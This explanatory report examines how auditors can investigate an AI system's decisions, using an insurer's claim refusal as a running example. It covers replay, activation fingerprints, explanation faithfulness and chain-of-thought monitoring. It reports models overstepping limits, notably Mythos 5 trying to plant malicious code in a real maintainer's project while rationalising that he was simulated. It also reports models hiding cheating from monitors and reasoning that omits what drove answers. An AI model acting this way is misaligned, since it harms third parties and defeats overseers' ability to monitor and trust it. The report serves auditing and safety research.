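Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues make a good case in *Auditing AI* that queries alone are often enough for an audit. They compare a query audit to crash-testing a car, which shows how the finished product behaves without requiring the tester to inspect every part or have an engineer's knowledge of how it works. An auditor can settle whether a hiring tool discriminates by querying the finished tool, but not by examining its training data or a description of its training method, because the same data can produce very different models.

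Outsiders can also run these audits. Vadlamani and colleagues list external researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users among those who typically have only query access. A consumer group could test the insurer's public claims page without the vendor's source code, though it might need permission to submit invented claims. It would be testing the system customers use, including the filters and prompts that a laboratory copy of the model would lack.

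Casper and colleagues argue that query access is too little for a rigorous audit. Besides leaving some inputs untested, they say, it prevents an auditor from examining components separately, so the auditor can't tell whether a model is harmless or a filter is catching its harmful outputs. Explanations based only on changing inputs and watching outputs are often misleading about causes. When an audit finds a fault, the developer learns little about how to fix it beyond training on the bad examples, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

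Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access, white-box and outside-the-box. With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's weights and activations and can retrain it to look for dormant abilities. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users according to their politics. If queries turn up no examples, that is some evidence that this kind of flattery won't occur. The evidence is much stronger if the auditor also finds that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

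Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights. This is meant to address the usual objection to giving auditors more than query access, which is that secrets will leak. They compare it with nuclear inspection and financial auditing, where outsiders already handle sensitive material under strict rules.

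Much of the disagreement is about what the audit is for. If a regulator wants to know whether the insurer refuses more than 5% of valid claims, queries to the deployed system are probably the best evidence available, and access to the weights would add little. Queries can't assure the regulator that some rare and serious failure will never happen. White-box methods might help, but Casper and colleagues admitted that nobody had worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly. A policyholder contesting a decision may want to know how it was made, and Cen and colleagues concede that queries to the finished system don't always reveal this.

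Because the system is modular, the insurer's own auditor can query the reader, the retriever and the scorer separately, which a customer can't do. The objection about hidden components therefore applies less strongly to the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In late 2026 two developers gave a few outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that outsiders could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

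EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories that the two sides set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

METR's terms have changed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms METR can publish more freely, but readers may not be able to check its reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators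 found most informative, although they could still share their highest-level conclusions about risk.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would give them away.
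- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that include intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read raw chains of thought, which OpenAI withholds from customers.
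- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce and Apollo both work under considerable limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask for redactions, although Transluce may tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

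In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

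Auditors have the strongest case for working inside a developer when problems arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development.

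The insurer's problem arose after release, in a system that OpenAI didn't assemble. OpenAI's four embedded assessors study its models and safeguards, and they don't have access to the insurer's orchestrator or the vendor's risk scorer. They might still discover something useful, such as a model's tendency to ignore part of a long prompt.

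## Can a past decision be reconstructed by running the component again?

The policyholder wants to know how one letter came about, which a refusal rate doesn't explain. An auditor might therefore try replay, running a component again on the input it received on Tuesday. If the language model writes the same letter from the same prompt, the auditor can change one part of the prompt at a time to see which part mattered. Hosted models usually can't be replayed exactly, partly because records are missing and partly because of how computers add numbers.

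### What an exact replay needs

An exact replay of a language model's output needs five things:

- The same weights. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider, which may have replaced the model since.
- The full input, including everything the orchestrator pasted into the prompt. Tracing libraries leave this out by default.
- The sampling settings and the seed, which is the starting number for the random-number generator behind the model's word choices. The settings may still be in the insurer's code. If nobody set a seed, there is probably no record of one.
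- The same arithmetic. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, promise identical outputs only on the same hardware and software, with the model divided among processors in the same way. Customers of a hosted model see none of this.
- Whatever the tools and other components returned during the run.

The insurer kept only the components' outputs, so it has little else to use in a rerun. The auditor should feed those recorded outputs to the model rather than call the other components again, because the retriever's documents may have changed since Tuesday and a tool that issues payments would issue another one. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* includes inputs, configurations, tool logs and a runnable copy of the system for each of its 220 failed runs. Researchers can restart a run partway through, which makes them slightly better at finding the step that went wrong.

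Simpler components are much easier to replay than a language model, even for someone who has the model's weights and the whole prompt. A risk scorer that applies a fixed formula and returned 0.82 on Tuesday should return 0.82 again if the vendor still has that day's version and data.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The same prompt can produce different answers even with the temperature set to zero. At that setting the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the seed should not matter, but the scores vary slightly from run to run.

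Computers store most of a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A language model does a huge number of such sums, so the order in which the computer adds the numbers can affect the model's results.

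In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order changes. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, gets exactly the same result every time when it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times. This counts against a common theory that blamed the GPU's many parallel processors because they can finish in an unpredictable order.

The order of the additions depends on batching. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. With a small batch, the software may split one long sum among several processors to keep them all occupied, while with a large batch it can give each processor a whole sum. The arithmetic for the insurer's prompt therefore varies slightly with the number of requests other customers send at the same time.

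Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

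Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Once a token changes, the texts diverge, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shifting batches. Answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most diverged almost completely.

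Different wording in a replayed letter may therefore be insignificant. Variation between runs matters more when the model was almost tied between refusing and paying a claim, because the replay may reach the opposite decision. Replay is least reliable for these borderline claims, which are probably the ones most worth disputing.

### Making a model repeatable

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. But the fix slowed the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with the first version of it and 42 seconds with an improved one.

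vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, soon added modes based on the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% in their main tests. The slowdown affects every request in the batch, including those that don't need a repeatable answer. When just one of 11 requests needed one, total speed fell by 56%.

The paper's own system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size chunks and redoes any tokens that differ. Customers can turn it on for individual requests, and in the 11-request test the total speed stayed within 3% of normal. The insurer would have to turn it on before the model answers, so it couldn't use it for refusals alone.

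Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant by adding dummy requests while the model generates text. In their tests, routines like those from Thinking Machines cut throughput by up to 74%. They report 15% to 324% higher throughput with their method than with such routines.

The repeatable modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that models gave to possible next tokens while varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and its use of cached text. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's repeatable mode gave matching scores in every test. On Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes gave mismatched scores in every category. A mismatch may not change the output text, but an auditor who assumed the mode was repeatable because of its name could mistake a rounding difference for a replaced model.

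Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built, has a formal proof of repeatability, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof doesn't cover a change of hardware, compiler or number format, so an auditor who replays the prompt years later may need the old machines as well as the old software.

### What an inexact replay is worth

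Suppose the insurer's scorer is a language model that approves the same claim in 70% of runs. An auditor who replays the claim 20 times can estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The estimate will usually fall between 50% and 90%. With 525 replays, the standard error is 2 points.

If the scorer approves a policyholder's claim in 70% of replays and rejects it in 30%, no number of replays will reveal which it did in the original run on Tuesday. The auditor needs a record of the output for that. If the record shows a rejection, the policyholder might still want to know from the replays that the scorer would have approved her claim on most other tries.

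Replays can also help an auditor choose between explanations. Suppose nobody knows whether the orchestrator cut the burst-pipe clause from the prompt. The model refuses the claim in 18 of 20 replays without the clause and in 2 of 20 with it. Tuesday's refusal is then about nine times as likely if the orchestrator cut the clause as if it left the clause in.

That is decent evidence, but the auditor also has to consider how often the orchestrator cuts clauses. If it does so for one claim in 100, the evidence raises the odds that it did so on Tuesday from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. In that case, the clause was probably in the prompt and the model refused anyway.

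### Recomputing the activations

If the prompt and the letter were both saved, an auditor with the weights can recompute the model's activations, which is more exact than generating a new letter. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the weights and the text up to that point, so the auditor can recover them, up to a small numerical error, by passing the full recorded text through the model. The seed doesn't matter because the model doesn't choose any words. Recomputation is also faster than writing the letter was, because the model can process all the tokens together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speedup at three to five times.

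Recovering a model's past activations by running it again requires all the text it processed the first time. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before writing a letter, those tokens affected its activations as it wrote the letter. Running it on the prompt and letter alone would produce the activations of a model that wrote the letter without reasoning first.

Recomputation means that nobody has to store the activations, which would take up a great deal of space. Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that each layer passes on 8,192 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, storing one vector per layer takes

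80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A run of 10,000 tokens would take about 13 GB, while the tokens themselves take about 40 KB at four bytes each. For 200,000 such runs a year, the insurer would need 2.6 petabytes for the activations or 8 GB for the tokens, plus one copy of the weights. Even the larger figure is an underestimate, because a layer computes many more numbers than it passes on.

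The numerical error is smaller for some activations than for others. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured this error in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, at one token position in each of 2,000 queries. The exponents, which set the rough size of a floating-point number, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values in each vector but for only 91.5% of all 4,096 values. An auditor can probably trust large activations more than small ones.

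The auditor could then apply several interpretability methods, which are ways of working out what a network's activations represent:

- A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations. It could test whether the model represented the damage as sudden or gradual.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. People can recognise and label some of these features.
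- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The auditor could take them from a run whose form says "burst pipe", insert them into the disputed run and see where they change the decision. Stored activations wouldn't be enough for this, because the model has to continue from the patched point.

None of these methods produces a plain statement of why the model refused the claim. For example, a probe can show that the model had a piece of information, but not that the model used it.

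Only someone with both the weights and the whole text can do this work. An insurer that ran gpt-oss and saved everything could do it. For a hosted GPT model, only OpenAI could, and under zero data retention it would need the insurer to supply the text. An outside auditor would depend on one or both companies.

### Checking a run with a fingerprint

Recomputed activations show what the auditor's copy of the model does with the text. They match Tuesday's activations only if the same model processed the text on Tuesday. A provider can make this checkable by saving a small fingerprint of the activations during the original run. TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed, works as follows:

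1. For every 32 tokens the model writes, the provider takes the 128 largest values in one vector from the last layer and packs them, with their positions, into 258 bytes.
2. A verifier later passes the full text through a trusted copy of the model and recomputes the same values.
3. The verifier compares the two sets. It tolerates small differences, which can arise when the two sides use different GPUs, and rejects larger ones.

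The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The fingerprints for a 10,000-token run would take up about 80 KB, twice as much as the tokens.

In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC never rejected an honest run or accepted a dishonest one. It caught substituted models and hidden instructions, including a short one to praise tacos. The verifier allows 38 mismatched exponents out of 128. Honest runs had at most 28 across different GPUs and software, while the taco instruction caused at least 67. These results look a little better than they should, because the researchers chose the limits after seeing some of the same results. For a model with 13 billion parameters, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

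Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail on subtler changes, such as a switch from two-byte to one-byte numbers. Their method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the whole vector instead of picking out its largest values. It distinguished a model from a copy with four-bit weights almost perfectly after two tokens, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) instead builds the fingerprint from sparse-autoencoder features, so the evidence of which model ran is also in a form used for interpretability.

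Activation fingerprints have a more serious gap. They show that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the letter, pass the finished letter through the advertised model and save the fingerprint from that pass. The letter and the fingerprint would then match.

Token-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, uses the seed to close most of this gap. Many programs choose a token by adding seeded random noise to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. A verifier who has the weights, the text and the seed can add the same noise and check whether the model would have picked each recorded token, so the provider doesn't have to save any activations. When the provider has run the model as claimed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

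Even a faulty copy of the model picks the right token most of the time, so the evidence has to build up over many tokens. Token-DiFR needed up to 300 tokens to detect four-bit weights and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a model that stores its cache less precisely. It can reveal accidental faults as well as cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

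Checking the disputed letter token by token is about as close to an exact replay as inexact arithmetic allows. The auditor follows the old letter at each step, so a near-tie between two possible tokens can't change the rest of the replay. If the tokens fit, the auditor has good evidence that the model wrote this letter from this prompt, as long as someone fixed the seed beforehand and nobody has altered the record. A short letter may not contain enough tokens to rule out a slightly altered copy of the model.

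### When only the provider has the weights

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a customer of a closed model never has the weights, full context and seed that these checks require. The provider would have to run the check itself, in a way that doesn't require the customer to trust it.

The provider can recompute part of the run inside secure hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a model into blocks of layers. The provider stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks and gives the customer a short code for each, which would expose any later change. The customer then chooses blocks at random, and a sealed part of the provider's processor recomputes them and returns only the result of the check. The weights never leave the provider. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong, checking ten of them has about a 65%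 chance of finding at least one. The method worked poorly for inference with a common two-byte number format, because ordinary rounding errors were large enough to hide tampering. Four-byte numbers reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and then demands proof of how the provider answered them. The provider logs about 1 KB per token, which reduces its throughput by at most about 1%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so the auditor can request proofs for only a small sample of answers.

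The check flagged at least 42% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model at reduced precision. These rates are high enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly, since the auditor can test thousands of requests and the estimated false alarm rate is below one in 100,000. The check is much less useful for a single refusal letter, which could easily pass even if the provider had used a smaller model or reduced precision.

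Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that it carried out a computation without revealing the weights or relying on secure hardware. They used to be too slow to be practical. Ong and colleagues estimated that one earlier system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Song reports a proof that took 450 seconds of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. A customer can check such a proof in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass, and stricter settings make the proofs slower.

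## Can a component be trusted to explain its decision afterwards?

The auditor could also skip the replays and ask the language model why it refused the claim. The model will almost certainly give a clear and plausible answer. How far the auditor can trust that answer depends on when the model wrote it and what text it could draw on.

An explanation of the refusal could be any of these:

- The reasoning text that the model wrote before the letter. It helped to produce the letter, though it may leave out things that mattered.
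- The provider's summary of the reasoning text, which customers of OpenAI's hosted models can't compare with the original.
- An account that someone requests later, for example by asking on Wednesday, "Why did you refuse this claim?" The model writes this after the letter, so it can't have influenced the letter at all.

### Why a later account can be a guess

A language model keeps no memory of Tuesday's run, so on Wednesday it can use only what someone sends it. If the auditor sends Tuesday's prompt, the letter and a question, the model must infer a reason from those documents, as any other reader would. If Tuesday's reasoning text included the line "score above 0.8, so look for a ground to refuse", but the insurer's software dropped that text, the most obvious reason left is the letter's sentence about a slow leak, and the model will probably repeat it.

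The explanation could be better if the auditor can give the same version of the model the full original text, including the reasoning. The model then recomputes nearly the same activations as when it made the decision, and its answer can draw on them, though it may not. With OpenAI's newer models, the auditor should ask the question in the original conversation, if it still exists, so that the earlier reasoning is available.

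The auditor can also test the explanation by giving the same documents and question to a different model. If that model's explanation is just as convincing, the auditor has no reason to think the first explanation drew on anything beyond the documents.

### Testing explanations with a planted hint

Researchers usually can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they supply a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. This is the standard test of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually produced the output:

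1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep the cases where the hint seems to have changed the answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't assume that longer explanations are more faithful.

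Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

How often the models' reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.6% for harmful hints but less than 2% for helpful ones. A model that reliably reports one kind of influence may therefore almost never report another.

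The most useful comparison for an auditor is between the reasoning and the answer. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young infers from this that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, an insurer that keeps only its letters, and not the reasoning, is likely to lose most of these acknowledgements.

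The exact rates are uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Some answers may also have changed by chance, as they can in replays, and in those cases the test would wrongly count reasoning that didn't mention the hint as unfaithful. The models Young tested predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates for those could be quite different.

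Still, the range gives an idea of how much an auditor can infer when the reasoning text omits a possible influence. Suppose the claim file contained a colleague's note calling the damage a slow leak, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that the note did or didn't sway the model. The reasoning text never mentions the note. Assuming the model's reasoning text never reports an influence that wasn't there, the probability that the note mattered falls from 50% to 38% if the text mentions 39.7% of such influences, and to 9% if it mentions 89.9%.

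The auditor could also edit the reasoning. Young describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. An insurer running gpt-oss could try this on the refusal, but a customer who can't read or edit the reasoning could not.

### Incomplete reasoning can still help a monitor

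Many safety researchers accept that reasoning text is often incomplete but still want to use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading this text for signs of intended misbehaviour is promising, even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as it does with every other known method of oversight. They also warn that the ability to monitor systems this way may be fragile.

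Monitorability is how reliably a monitor (a person or, more often, another model) can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning text. It requires less than faithfulness does. If a coding model writes "the tests are hard, so I'll make the program pretend to pass", a monitor can catch the cheating even if the text omits half of what produced the code. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which monitors caught more cheating of this kind when they could read the reasoning as well as the model's actions and outputs. But the 2025 work also found that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating.

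Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced three types of monitorability test in 2025:

- An intervention test adds something to the input and checks whether the monitor can find its influence in the reasoning.
- A process test checks whether the monitor can find the steps behind a correct answer, such as the theorems in a proof.
- An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning what the output is like, for instance whether a program cheats.

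Fu and colleagues show that the intervention test can make a monitor look better than it is. Let *p*₁ be the share of claims the model refuses when the file contains the colleague's note, and *p*₀ the share it refuses without the note. The note caused at least a fraction *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the refusals with the note. If the monitor reports the note's influence in a fraction *T* of all refusals with the note, OpenAI's measure of the monitor's sensitivity is *T*/*R*, capped at 1.

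With 100 claims, the model might refuse 50 with the note and 10 without it. The note then caused at least 40 of the 50 refusals. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50, *T* is 0.6, *R* is 0.8 and the measure is 75%. That assumes all 30 flags landed on the 40 refusals that the note caused. In the worst case, ten of them landed on refusals that would have happened anyway, and the monitor caught only 20 of the 40. The true detection rate is therefore somewhere between

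(*T* + *R* − 1)/*R* = 50% and *T*/*R* = 75%.

This gap closes only when the model never refuses without the note, so more claims won't close it. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

The choice between the upper and lower bound of a monitorability score can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how added information affected their answers, and the models' monitorability scores generally improved. But on one set of logic problems, a small Qwen model's score rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.22 using the lower.

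*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports a method that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it shouldn't teach the model to evade one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Fu and colleagues object that such a reward can also encourage the model to include information unrelated to the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect.

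It is less clear whether reasoning text will stay useful without such training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at shaping their reasoning on request, which should make it harder for them to hide things in it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control with results on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the task and the test. A model's lack of control over its reasoning is therefore only a rough guide to how well a monitor can read that reasoning.

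OpenAI was more pessimistic by November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from its alignment team, found that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning, and that some common kinds of training can increase models' control over the reasoning they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some safety researchers think this has already started with Astra.

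Monitorability scores also describe performance over many runs, whereas the insurer's auditor has to explain a single refusal. An incriminating sentence in the reasoning text for that refusal would be a strong lead, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Checking a companion's claims against its logs

An auditor can directly check a component's claims about itself when they concern events that leave records. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, did this with Lita, an AI companion they built and ran for about a month in the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. They compared Lita's self-descriptions with the users' opinions, the logs of everything it wrote to memory, and its source code, and classified each claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved".

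Lita had three layers of long-term memory: facts, observations about each user's habits, and notes on how Lita itself was changing. The last two layers were supposed to merge similar entries and increase the confidence assigned to them with each repetition.

| Memory layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Did entries build on each other as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Yes |
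| Users' habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Lita's account of itself | 184 | 50 | No |

Every entry in the two faulty layers ended with its starting confidence of 0.3. The cause was in the source code. The program split entries into words at the spaces and counted two entries as similar if they had at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

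Lita kept talking fluently, and nothing in its conversation revealed the fault. Users rated its memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale and its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the program had discarded 73.6% of its observations about them. It kept the smallest share for the heaviest user, 12 of 61 observations, compared with 10 of 15 for the lightest user.

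Ikeda and Ishikawa compared six claims with the available evidence. The evidence supported the claims that Lita remembered past conversations and that it was "sensitive to sound", in the sense that it used sound-related words about five times as often as the users did. Two other claims were that Lita understood users' interests and that conversations had changed it. The records contradicted the idea that either happened through the designed mechanism, but Lita might still have understood or changed in some other way. The remaining two claims were unresolved, as were four more statements that nobody audited.

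The system's own builders ran this small audit, and users rated statements that another model had drafted from Lita's notes and one of the builders had revised. These limitations don't affect the finding about memory, which comes from the logs and the code. The same approach would work on the insurer's system. If the language model's explanation includes the claim that it "checked the policy for burst-pipe cover", auditors could use a log of calls to the retriever to check whether any search took place.

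### When a model's answers don't match its actions

A model's stated opinion of an action can also be a misleading guide to what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, investigated a serious example from July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In one run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

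In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the run in a simulation, starting from the point where the model was about to submit the code. The model would normally continue from a summary of its earlier work, so they added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

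After about four additions, the model usually described the attack in its answers as harmful and out of bounds. When it continued the task instead of answering, it went on with the attack in every sample, even after all 16 additions. A further section explicitly telling it not to attack had much more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged that real people would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Mythos 5 also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, without any evidence for this.

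The reasoning text didn't fully explain the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because ordinary mistakes would probably have supported stopping at least occasionally. A monitor that accepted the stated reasons could easily miss the problem.

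All of these findings come from simulated hacking exercises, and some models wrote that they might be in a simulation, so the findings may not apply to insurance claims. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have affected direct answers more than behaviour on long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about training that they needed to test this.

Asking a component a question in isolation gives it a different task from the one it had in the original run. If the insurer's model answers that refusing a valid burst-pipe claim would be wrong, it can evidently recognise the error when asked. To find out whether it makes the error, the auditor has to give it the claim along with everything else in Tuesday's prompt.

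### Turning an explanation into tests

A later explanation can still save the auditor time by suggesting where to look. Asking the model for five possible reasons for the refusal takes very little effort, and one of them may be something the auditor hadn't considered. The auditor then needs to check each reason without relying on the model's own explanations.

| Reason the model gives | How the auditor can check it |
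|---|---|
| The form gave the cause as a water leak | Compare the document reader's stored output with the policyholder's form |
| No clause in the prompt covered burst pipes | Read the stored prompt, or compare its token count with rebuilt versions |
| The risk score was too high | Replay the prompt many times with 0.82 and with a lower score |
| The invoice suggested gradual damage | See whether the prompt contained the invoice, then replay with that wording changed |

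Specific reasons are the easiest to test. The auditor could ask the model which single fact would have changed its decision, then change that fact and replay the prompt. If the model names the risk score but refuses just as often when the score is changed to 0.2, the auditor can probably drop that explanation. If the refusals stop, the score can affect the decision, but the auditor still needs Tuesday's prompt to know whether the model received the score that day.

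## Can the component that caused a failure be found?

An auditor checking possible reasons for the refusal may find that more than one component made a mistake. The next task is what researchers call failure attribution, which means identifying the component responsible for a failed run and the step at which it went wrong. The insurer needs the answer to know what to repair. In published tests, the better methods usually identify the right component, but they miss the exact step about half the time in short runs and more often in long ones. Attribution is difficult partly because "responsible" has more than one reasonable meaning.

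### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. They treat a run *τ* as a series of steps, with one component acting at each. *Z*(*τ*) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose component *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Keep everything before that step, replace the mistake with a correct action, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run *τ*′. The mistake is decisive if

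*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0,

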